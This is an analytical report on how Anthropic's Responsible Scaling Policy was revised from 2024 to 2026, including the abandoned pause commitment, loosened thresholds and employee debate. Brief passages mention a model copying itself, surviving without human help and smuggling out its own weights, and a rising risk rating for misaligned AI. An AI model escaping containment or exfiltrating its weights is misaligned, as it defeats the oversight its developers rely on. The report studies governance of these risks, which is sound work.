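In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and promote it to AI companies. About a year after Anthropic adopted its policy, he began spending much of his time advising the company on it. By February 2025, a month after he joined full-time, he was pushing for what became version 3.0.

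Karnofsky reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer and advised teams across the company on how to meet the ASL-3 commitments. He also worked on the public report on how Anthropic had met them, and that experience seems to have shaped his ideas for the rewrite. Afterwards, when colleagues proposed changing a safeguard, someone would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky liked this effect, which discouraged changes that increased risk but didn't forbid any particular change. Risk Reports apply the same pressure more widely.

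He says he always regarded the first policy as a draft that the company would revise. He was frustrated that people came to treat it as a "sacred cow", and says he would have proposed something far less ambitious in 2023 if he had expected this.

### His case for the change

Karnofsky began his argument with a success of the old policy. He thought that a public goal, supported by leadership, had made Anthropic more robust to jailbreaks than it would otherwise have been. That work required help from many teams with other priorities, including those that ran the production systems, dealt with customer complaints and handled requests for exemptions. He concluded that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

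Karnofsky thought the targets for more powerful models were not close to achievable. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. As a result, preparation lost its urgency. Staff could try long shots, or improve security step by step and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

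As part of his evidence for this, he quoted RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, the level meant to withstand the best-resourced states, is "currently not possible". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Williams and Freund identify the ASL-4 standard with Level 4, which could have been possible even if Level 5 was not.

He also thought the policy was distorting Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, which would greatly harm the company and, he believed, do little to benefit the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to any.

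This is a serious admission from someone so close to the decisions. But Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let an independent body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, which would have taken the judgement away from people with so much at stake. Karnofsky considered outside review too untested for a firm commitment at that stage. Version 3.0 also leaves some of the incentive in place, because a finding that a model is highly capable can still lead to a mandatory outside review or a delay.

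Karnofsky next argued that a company may be unable to show that a risk is low without being able to show that it is high. Nine months after activating the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and after considerable effort that included a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from weapons was high. He expected the same pattern at higher thresholds, perhaps for a long time. Under the old policy, a company would have to stop once it could no longer show that the risk was low, even if it could not yet convince anyone else of the danger.

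For that reason, he doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade governments or competitors to act. He thought it would look alarmist, encourage rivals and probably help them raise money and recruit. He thought stopping alone might be right under some future conditions, which he had described in a private document, but he did not trust his ability to define those conditions enough to commit to them in advance.

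Karnofsky also considered two gentler alternatives, keeping the old commitments until the last moment and publishing the Roadmap alongside them. He thought that waiting would prolong the distortions and send other companies a worse signal, that safety promises last only until they become inconvenient. He thought publishing both would give staff two conflicting sets of priorities.

Much of this depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the promise to pause. Karnofsky did not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of such a policy, and Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to. If they are right, the promise mainly distorted the company's judgement and misled the public. If there was a reasonable chance that Anthropic would have paused, or fear of a pause was motivating its safety work, the company gave up more than Karnofsky's argument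 implies.

### Doubts inside the company

Karnofsky wrote that people commonly accepted the rewrite as necessary and reasonable, but were reluctant and sad about it. He did not share the sadness, except about the political climate. He did not say who these people were, but since he published on the day of the release, they must have known about the change beforehand. They were probably employees or outsiders who had seen a draft.

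He mentioned receiving many questions in "private feedback on previews of the new RSP and associated materials". Many were about presentation, such as whether a particular audience would take away the wrong message. He did not say who received the previews, how long they had to comment, or whether their comments changed the policy. So Anthropic consulted some people before the Board's decision, although the amendment clause did not require it to consult staff.

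Karnofsky said there had been "a fair amount of discussion (particularly within the company)" about whether the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments, now that Anthropic would no longer promise to delay development until it met its safety targets. He called this an open question and gave several reasons for optimism. The discussion is the clearest sign that employees questioned a central part of the rewrite before its release.

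He thought people had worked on the old policy's safety targets mainly because everyone knew the company had announced them and leadership supported them, rather than because of the threat of a pause. Anyone who put a target at risk met resistance. He thought the Roadmap could have the same effect, because missing a goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. He admitted that this was a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training models, but expected more specific and realistic goals to make up for some of the difference. He compared this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster if he were trying to beat his own record than the world record.

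The comparison depends on the goals staying fixed, but Anthropic can change the Roadmap. It has promised only to try to avoid weakening goals because it cannot meet them. Karnofsky considered this a reasonable balance between flexibility and rigidity. He did not say whether Anthropic added the promise in response to its employees' concerns.

Employees had a more direct influence on the Roadmap's goals. For each proposed goal, the drafters asked whose help it would need and whether those people thought it was feasible, so staff could probably get a goal changed or dropped if they thought it was unrealistic. They did not necessarily have a say in the decision to give up the commitment to pause.

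### Objections to the broken commitment

Many critics objected less to the new documents than to the loss of a promise people had relied on. A commenter who appears to be Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He added that when he complained that the company had broken a vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities, they told him to hold Anthropic to the policy. Another critic argued that the promise to pause was the main reason many people had supported such policies, and that some had based career decisions on it.

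Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment. He thought there was probably some truth in the complaints, but was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what, or who had relied on it. He said he would never have agreed that later versions would change only in their details. Habryka exempted him from the criticism and recalled that Karnofsky had always been clear about this. Another participant disagreed, citing earlier writing in which Karnofsky described companies delaying AI development if their safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky replied that he had always presented such commitments as a route to regulation, and had generally discussed exceptions for reckless competitors.

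He also argued that Anthropic had always warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The history collected by Williams and Freund only partly supports this. In the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it broadened this exception to cover any competitor that had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who learned about the policy in its first year had good reason to think ordinary competition would not release Anthropic from its promise.

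Anthropic did not use the exception in February 2026, so the public never saw it tested. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic described a world in which cautious developers pause while careless ones set the pace, but wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". By changing the rule in anticipation, Anthropic avoided having to declare an emergency, which Karnofsky thought would alarm nobody and teach other companies that they could discard their promises.

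Critics asked what a commitment is worth if the company can change it at any time. Karnofsky answered that the rewrite had taken a year of hard work, so "we can revise anytime" was a poor description. He wanted future changes to meet some resistance, but less than he had faced. A year of persuasion is a real obstacle, but it depends on the people in charge being hard to persuade, since the formal procedure has no minimum period for deliberation.

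One commenter questioned the distinction between careful and careless developers, arguing that a careful company is no longer careful if it drops its restrictions to keep up with a careless one. Karnofsky would presumably answer that Anthropic still does more than its rivals to reduce risk, and can do so only while it remains competitive. That may be true, but the same reasoning could justify almost any concession as long as a competitor is worse.

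Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund feared that some would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. But Karnofsky did not expect companies without a genuine interest in safety to keep a promise to pause. He hoped they would face pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but acknowledged that the policy did not require anyone to make the reports good.

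People also disagreed about how hard Anthropic was working for regulation. The company's argument implied that only industry-wide rules could keep the risks low. Karnofsky agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and one reader complained that he had buried such an important sentence in a long post. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was lobbying less than its own argument implied it should. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* objected that political climates change, so a hostile one is a poor reason to stop setting an example.

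Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it, mainly because an honest statement of what Anthropic would do seemed better than a commitment it would not keep. Others remained unconvinced. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included the abandoned commitment in a list of complaints about Anthropic's conduct, which thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

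### Delays without a commitment

Chief executive Dario Amodei answered Calvin with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that one of the nine concerned Mythos-class models. Anthropic first had them in February 2026, the month of the rewrite, but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. Version 3.0 had no threshold for cyber operations, so no such threshold can have caused the delay.

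In November, Anthropic went further and postponed the initial training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, according to the Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026). Amodei denied that a security incident was the cause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presented Anthropic's own steps as voluntary.

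These decisions support Karnofsky's claim that giving up a commitment to pause did not mean going ahead whatever the risk. They fit less well with the idea that a company gains nothing by slowing down alone. Anthropic's shares even rose on news of the pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But a delay of weeks is a much easier test than the several-year pause Karnofsky feared. A company can also end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, which was the critics' original concern.

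In the same essay, Amodei asked American lawmakers for a rule that resembles the one Anthropic had dropped. According to InfoCom, the rule would make it possible to block the training or use of a model if its capabilities exceeded certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. His request is consistent with the argument for version 3.0, since a law would bind Anthropic's competitors too.

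### Staff influence or leadership choice

Amodei and the Board approved version 3.0 unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME article. Karnofsky could argue for the change and write it but did not have the authority to adopt it.

Anthropic's leaders seem to have had their own reasons for the rewrite, rather than simply adopting an employee's argument. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He did not think it made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy itself, Anthropic also puts competition first among its reasons. Karnofsky agreed that a pause by Anthropic alone would be futile, but he described the rewrite as "first and foremost" a correction of design flaws, not a response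 to any recent discovery that regulation was unlikely. He acknowledged that people at the company had different accounts of what had changed, and called the official announcement the leadership's version.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributes a remark about no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast" to an unnamed board member. The remark may not be evidence of a director's view, because Karnofsky used almost the same image in his post and Semafor may have mistaken him for a director.

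Futurism pointed to another possible influence. At the time of the rewrite, the Trump administration was reportedly threatening Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract because the company objected to its models being used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute cannot have prompted the rewrite, since Karnofsky was pushing for it months before Anthropic signed the contract in the summer of 2025. It could have affected the timing of the decision, but the dispute was reportedly about how the military could use Claude, and dropping the promise to pause would not have resolved it.

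The main evidence for Karnofsky's influence is his own account, and people can exaggerate their part in events. But he had little to gain by exaggerating, because he was claiming responsibility for a decision he expected to upset many of his readers. He also gives specific dates, and Williams and Freund also name him as the project's leader. It is reasonable to accept that he started pushing for the change early, kept at it for a year and shaped the design, especially the separation of industry recommendations, Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

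It is harder to say whether Anthropic would have kept the commitment without Karnofsky, but it would probably have loosened the policy at some point. Its leaders expected their models to reach the higher thresholds within about two years, and would then have faced a pause they did not believe in. Karnofsky probably had the most influence on the timing and on what replaced the old rules. He does not explain why the process took a year. Leaders may have resisted, colleagues may have objected, or the drafting may simply have taken that long.

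He was also in an unusual position, because Anthropic employed him to work on the policy and he reported to one of the two people who could propose a change to it. In his account, he does not name the employees who doubted that the Roadmap would be as strong as the old commitments. Their doubts did not bring back the promise to delay, but they may have affected parts of the text in ways nobody has described.

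## Smaller revisions from 2024 to 2026

Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for any of the other revisions as Karnofsky did for version 3.0. Anthropic called four of them minor (versions 2.1, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3). Some edits only tidied the text, and version 3.2 strengthened oversight, but several others raised the level of danger at which a safeguard or review applies.

### Version 2.0: fewer fixed rules

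In October 2024, Anthropic replaced many of the exact rules in its first policy with general ones. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, partly because of a missed deadline. Anthropic gave another reason in the changelog, writing that the shorter cycle had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods. The people who ran the tests probably noticed this first, so the change may reflect their complaints, but Anthropic did not credit them.

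The first policy required testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. It also required a sixfold buffer, so that testers would be warned while a model was still well short of a dangerous level. In version 2.0, Anthropic instead asked testers to match the effort it would expect from an adversary, and to estimate informally how further scaling would change the results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also said it had not fully met the buffer rule.

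The Board of Directors had approved Anthropic's fixed tests in advance. Anthropic replaced the tests with a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold, arguing that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. The change gave more influence to the employees who write the case and the two executives who accept it, and it removed a check by the directors.

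Anthropic also loosened its treatment of models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. The first policy required stronger safeguards for models with this ability. Version 2.0 made the ability a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not need ASL-3 protection. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the two versions, found a related change in the security rules. The old policy covered "containment", which was meant to include a model smuggling out its own weights as well as people stealing them. The new one covered only "security", although the comparison noted that the old ASL-3 rules had done little about models escaping.

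Other parts of version 2.0 were stricter. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research, expanded the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and introduced written reports that employees can comment on. Overall, the revision added procedure but made it harder for outsiders to point to a specific rule Anthropic had broken.

### Version 2.1 and the promise to define ASL-4

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. This tightened the policy, because models that reached the threshold would require more than ASL-3 safeguards.

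Splitting the AI research threshold in two probably loosened it. When Anthropic introduced version 2.0 in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, it expected a model at the single threshold to need stronger security, "potentially ASL-4 or higher standards". After the split, only a dramatic acceleration of AI progress called for more than ASL-3 security. Two months later, Greenblatt argued that the lower threshold should trigger ASL-4 security, which was close to what Anthropic itself had suggested.

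In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a commitment from its first policy, in 2023, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed the missing definition on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. He reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had released the model without meeting the earlier requirement.

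An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and referred him to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the safety levels meant. After he published, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also required Anthropic to define "warning sign evaluations" before training an ASL-3 model. These tests would show when a model was approaching the next level, and the current policy did not include them.

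Both sides had a point. Anthropic had written down the higher thresholds and concluded before releasing Opus 4 that the model did not need ASL-4 protection. But tests defined in advance are valuable because a company cannot adjust them after seeing how its new model performs. A threshold that describes an ability in a sentence or two leaves much more room for judgement.

The spokesperson's reference to October 2024 was also incomplete. In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had decided "not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level's evaluations, which implies that the commitment had been in force until then. Anthropic therefore dropped it about seven weeks before releasing the first model it would have applied to. The release in May did not break the policy then in force. Training of Opus 4 had probably begun before the end of March, while the commitment was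 still in force, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would have counted it as an ASL-3 model then.

Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into numbered levels, so a promise tied to "the next level" added needless complexity. It replaced that promise with one to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new promise is easier to keep, since a review can end without producing a new test.

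Lovely also objected that Anthropic had drawn little attention to the change. The main version history on its website did not mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page did. He wanted the company to flag more clearly any change important enough to go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time" and pointed to the formal amendment process. Neither the changelog nor the spokesperson's replies identified who had wanted the promise removed.

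### Version 3.1: a clearer research threshold

Version 3.1 followed five weeks after the February 2026 rewrite. In version 3.0, Anthropic had described the AI research threshold as AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, and it chose the first meaning.

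The first meaning sets a higher bar. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, which would increase effective compute 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily achieve that.

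Anthropic also changed the baseline. Progress now had to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, regardless of the pace between 2018 and 2024. Although Anthropic had played down both edits prompted by readers, it conceded in the changelog that the threshold edit involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its original intent.

The other edit that Anthropic credited to readers concerned its freedom to pause. Version 3.1 states that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the policy does not require it. This was a clarification, since version 3.0 did not prevent voluntary pauses, and it did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

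Version 3.1 states that Anthropic may use internal feedback on Risk Reports "to improve or refine the report itself". The changelog lists this as a third change, but the website announcement omits it. It was potentially the most useful of the three for employees, because it allowed their criticism to alter a report before the chief executive and the RSO approved it. Anthropic did not credit anyone with suggesting the change.

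On the same day, Anthropic changed its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects, so it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for running them. It had also finished an internal report on how different rules for retaining data could improve its safeguards.

### Version 3.2: new powers for the Trust

At the end of April 2026, Anthropic tightened its rules on outside review. The LTBT can now request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, even where the policy does not otherwise require a review. Anthropic must carry out the review, and the LTBT can choose whether it is public or private.

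Anthropic must also get the LTBT's approval for its choice of reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the trustees. It must also brief them regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. Without these briefings, the trustees might not know when a review was worth requesting. Anthropic listed these powers in the changelog without giving a reason or naming anyone who had asked for them.

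On May 8, METR (2026) published an outside review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. Anthropic had given METR additional non-public material. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, and found significant problems with the rigour of the argument.

The LTBT had not used its new power by the time of the August Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). That report would have been a natural candidate for its use, because Anthropic disclosed there that its filters against biological weapons had not been running for eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic also corrected its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

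### Version 3.3: a different test for novel weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for models that could help people develop new chemical or biological weapons. The explanation in the changelog was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The main differences are these:

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model must be able to do | "Significantly help" people make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier |
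| Example of the people it helps | A moderately resourced team backed by experts | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| How much of the work it must make possible | Not specified | Everything from design to deployment that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

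A model could meet the first test without meeting the second. For example, it could save a leading specialist already on a team months of work by searching the literature and finding errors in her plans. That would be significant help, but the model would not have replaced an expert the team lacked. Or it could give a team without a specialist excellent advice on most of the project but poor advice on one essential stage. The team would still have to recruit someone, so the model would again fall short of the new threshold.

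In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the technical report published with that model, Anthropic called the change a "clarification" of what it had always meant. It added that its earlier arguments for why models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. This does not show that the two thresholds are equivalent. The arguments would also work if the new threshold is harder to reach, because a model too weak to help significantly is also too weak to replace a specialist.

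In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, thezvi called the new test "strictly harder" and the change a weakening of the policy. He argued that a model could be dangerous without replacing a leading expert, because it could remove several of the many obstacles to developing such a weapon. He also doubted that the project would need such an expert, since a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-tier virologists. He could see why Anthropic might take its position, but disliked its description of the change. He had learned of version 3.3 only from the system card.

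"Strictly" is slightly too strong, because Anthropic also lowered the damage threshold. A model that could replace a specialist in developing a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would meet the new test but not the old one. But the new test also requires a model to provide more help, which probably matters more for most models, so on balance the revision loosened the policy.

The difference soon mattered when Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8. Anthropic reasoned largely that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had not crossed the threshold because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad. Anthropic was uncertain how much Opus 4.8 might speed up the work of people who already had the expertise. That uncertainty would have been central under the old wording, which gave an expert-backed team as its example. The Next Web reported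 that by August Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give significant help to the relevant groups, but found that they did not meet the new threshold.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 for these dangers only with automated evaluations, without expert testers or trials with human participants. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another outside commentary, questioned this decision because the threshold had just changed and Opus 4.8 had beaten Mythos Preview on two of the tests. It also rejected the word "clarification".

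If a model crosses the weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to give policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats. It would also have to discuss the crossing in a Risk Report. A higher threshold postpones all of these steps. Crossing it would not by itself require Anthropic to delay a model or commission an outside review.

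A second edit in version 3.3 changed when Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a new model. Under version 3.1, it had to do so if the model was significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report. It now has to do so only if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, including in system cards. Anthropic had already published such an analysis of Mythos Preview, so a weaker model such as Opus 4.8 did not require a new one, though Anthropic discussed its risks anyway. The edit makes the requirement apply less often, though the changelog describes it only as a refinement.

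### Version 3.4: the research threshold again

In July 2026, Anthropic revised the AI research threshold to settle a question that had "come up in discussion". Under the revision, a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress was steady or slowing.

Suppose that AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. Growth in computing power then slows, which would cut progress to 5 points a year, but AI tools keep it at 10. This satisfies the main part of the test in version 3.1, because progress is twice what Anthropic would expect without AI. Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed significantly, so it would have to reach 20 points a year. Anthropic also required further acceleration to be "likely", where version 3.1 had only required it to be possible.

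Anthropic said the threshold is meant to detect the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. It argued that this has not begun if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up. That argument is reasonable for that purpose, but the threshold also determines when the strongest remaining commitments on outside review and delay apply. Raising it loosened those commitments, even if Anthropic only meant to improve the definition.

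The change probably made no difference to the August Risk Report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. That speedup also seems to fall short of the test in version 3.1. Discussing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) found the new research wording harder to follow but acceptable, and objected instead to the weapons threshold.

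Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees entitled to read an unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share with everyone in a growing company. But the policy relies partly on employees with access to the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. Fewer employees can now compare the two versions, although the minimum of 200 is still a large group.

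Two of the remaining changes affected the public more directly. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, at least in general terms. It said it was already doing this. But a report can now omit models released in the 30 days before publication, because Anthropic wanted time to make the reports more thorough than its system cards.

### Who prompted the changes

The only people Anthropic has credited with prompting changes in these revisions are the "readers" whose comments led to two edits in version 3.1. They commented after publication, so they were most likely members of the public, though employees read the policy too. In the changelog, Anthropic attributed the threshold edit to "further discussion" without identifying the participants.

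Anthropic was similarly vague about the discussion behind version 3.4. Someone applying the definition would probably ask whether slowing progress could hide a large contribution from AI. Employees who assess models could therefore plausibly have taken part, but an executive, a trustee or an outside reviewer could also have raised the question. METR had criticised Anthropic's assessment of automated research two months earlier, but Anthropic did not mention METR's review in the changelog.

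Public criticism had no documented effect on these revisions either. Anthropic answered Lovely's questions without restoring the promise about ASL-4, and it kept the new weapons wording in version 3.4 after thezvi objected to it.

The August Risk Report offers an unusual view of disagreement inside Anthropic, though over a risk rating rather than the policy itself. Anthropic had one of its Claude models check part of a draft against internal documents and Slack messages, and it published the model's review. According to The Next Web, the review described the decision to raise the risk rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The policy's changelog has no comparable account of who argued for or against an amendment, so most of any influence employees had on these revisions, whether to loosen or tighten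 them, is unrecorded.

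## What employees have said, and what keeps them from saying more

Apart from Karnofsky, at least three Anthropic employees have publicly discussed the February 2026 rewrite under their own names. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of the technical staff, supports it. Sam Bowman and Evan Hubinger, who both work on alignment, accept it because they think the old approach depended on political conditions that never arose. All three spoke after the Board had adopted the new text, so their statements show what they think of it but provide little evidence of how it came about. No named current or former employee is known to have publicly objected to any of the revisions.

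### Support and reluctant acceptance

In an online exchange with critics, Hatfield-Dodds said he thought version 3 was a better response to Anthropic's situation than earlier versions. Governments had mostly done less about catastrophic AI risk than he had hoped in 2023 and 2024, and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments. He denied that Anthropic had changed the policy because it had become too burdensome. He objected to version 2 because he thought following it would not have led to good outcomes.

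Bowman sounded less satisfied. He was responding to davidad, an AI researcher outside the company, who had written that voluntary commitments to slow down were a nice idea in 2024, when they might have been small steps towards an international agreement. Davidad thought such an agreement was no longer plausible, and Bowman agreed. Bowman did not say whether he shared davidad's view that racing was now the right move.

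Bowman described the rewrite as an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage when prospects for regulation and coordination are poor. "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point, which is sad," he wrote. He thought the new commitments still carried some weight, especially the promise of more transparency that third parties could verify. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that a company cannot find out which firm commitments work best by making some and then replacing them, because commitments made that way would not be firm.

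Hubinger said people should now place less weight on the original theory of how responsible scaling policies reduce risk. He had always argued that the theory depended heavily on governments turning the policies into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. He described version 3 as relying on transparency instead. His comments explain why the old policy no longer made sense to him, but they are a weak endorsement of the new one.

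Supporters of the change disagree about the main reason for it. Bowman and Hubinger gave politics as the main reason, whereas Karnofsky described the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws. A better political climate would strengthen the case for bringing back something like the old commitments if politics was the reason, but it might not if the design was at fault.

One participant in the discussion of Karnofsky's post questioned the claim that regulation had failed to arrive. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers requires companies to proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable, and new laws in California and New York require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. The participant asked, if these did not stop Anthropic from dropping its commitments, what kind of regulation would have. But a law that makes a company follow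 its own framework does not stop the company from rewriting it. The European code sets a standard for the risk itself, though by the participant's own account, companies assess that risk using the same methods as in their voluntary policies. Neither the state laws nor the code seems to be the kind of regulation Hubinger was hoping for.

### Updating the policy and violating it

Hatfield-Dodds has a public list of personal red lines for Anthropic's conduct. One is a severe or wilful violation of the policy, or misleading the public about it. A critic asked why version 3 did not count, since Anthropic had predictably changed the policy once it became too costly. Hatfield-Dodds answered that updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions". As examples of serious or wilful violations, he listed:

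- going ahead on the ground that Anthropic adds little to the existing risk, without the approval of both the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust;
- breaking the promises to pause and take safety measures that apply when Anthropic is in the lead;
- knowingly putting misleading content in a Risk Report;
- redacting too much from the Risk Reports that external reviewers receive;
- retaliating against someone who reports noncompliance.

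He cited specific clauses for three of these, and the clauses correspond to sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). All five concern what the company does under the current text, so an amendment alone could not trigger any of them. Some would be hard to detect from outside. For example, a reader of a Risk Report cannot easily tell that a passage is knowingly misleading. This standard therefore relies heavily on employees noticing a violation and being willing to act.

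Hatfield-Dodds wrote that an amendment he considered bad, even if it followed the procedure, might well cross either of two other red lines, by convincing him that Anthropic was net bad for the world or by destroying his trust in the integrity of its leaders. Version 3 had done neither. He did not specify what a future revision would have to contain to cross those lines.

Another critic focused on the second half of Hatfield-Dodds's red line, misleading the public. The critic guessed that most people had understood the policy as a commitment not to release dangerous systems, rather than a commitment not to release them without first announcing a change of mind. At the very least, the critic said, many people in the AI safety community were confused about this, and Anthropic could easily have corrected them. In the critic's view, Hatfield-Dodds could only accept that Anthropic had misled the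 public, show that the public had known the commitment was revocable, or deny that such a commitment implies a promise to keep it in place.

Hatfield-Dodds is right about the procedure, since the policy always allowed amendments. But his distinction is only useful to outsiders if Anthropic rarely changes a rule that is about to constrain it. In his commentary on the August 2026 Risk Report, thezvi expected a leading AI company to change its threshold, or get around it, if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. He also expected such a company to take precautions with an obviously risky model that technically stayed below the threshold. He thought companies should be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would avoid strict ones, but he wanted the rules to be much harder to change, especially when a decision was pending.

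Hatfield-Dodds also offered to read concrete suggestions for improving the current policy and to argue internally for any he agreed with, although he doubted that further public engagement was a good use of his time. This suggests that at least one employee with no formal role in amendments thinks he can advocate for them. An outsider's idea could also reach the text this way without anyone outside Anthropic knowing how it got there, though no amendment is known to have come about like this.

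### What employees told outsiders about the old policy

The main source for what employees said privately before the rewrite is Habryka, who recalls them repeatedly calling the policy binding. As he remembers it, none of them said it depended on other companies adopting similar policies, and the most they conceded was that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what an effective one looked like. Habryka considered that drastically different from making the whole commitment conditional on competitors.

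This is one outsider's recollection of private conversations, and he does not name most of the employees. When some of the conversations took place, he was already complaining that Anthropic had broken its vaguer promise about AI capabilities, which may have affected what he remembered. Ruben Bloom, who has also worked on LessWrong, gives his account some support. Bloom recalled employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic was committed to not pushing the frontier. He wrote that after Anthropic abandoned that idea, the policy became the new reason to worry less about the company.

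In one written exchange, a critic complained that the first version of the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or what safeguards would allow it to continue. Hubinger replied that the critic had evidently not read the policy, and pointed to its promise to stop scaling, or hold back new models, if Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind. He added that the security conditions alone could trigger a pause, and that he saw a substantial chance the commitments would force one at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

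After the rewrite, Hubinger argued that Habryka was misusing this exchange. The critic had said that the policy did not make the conditions for a pause clear, and Hubinger said he had only pointed to where it did, not claimed that Anthropic would never change those conditions. Habryka replied that the conditions had never been clear because the most important one was unwritten: Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, since otherwise they would change the policy. He added that people had raised this concern in the same discussion.

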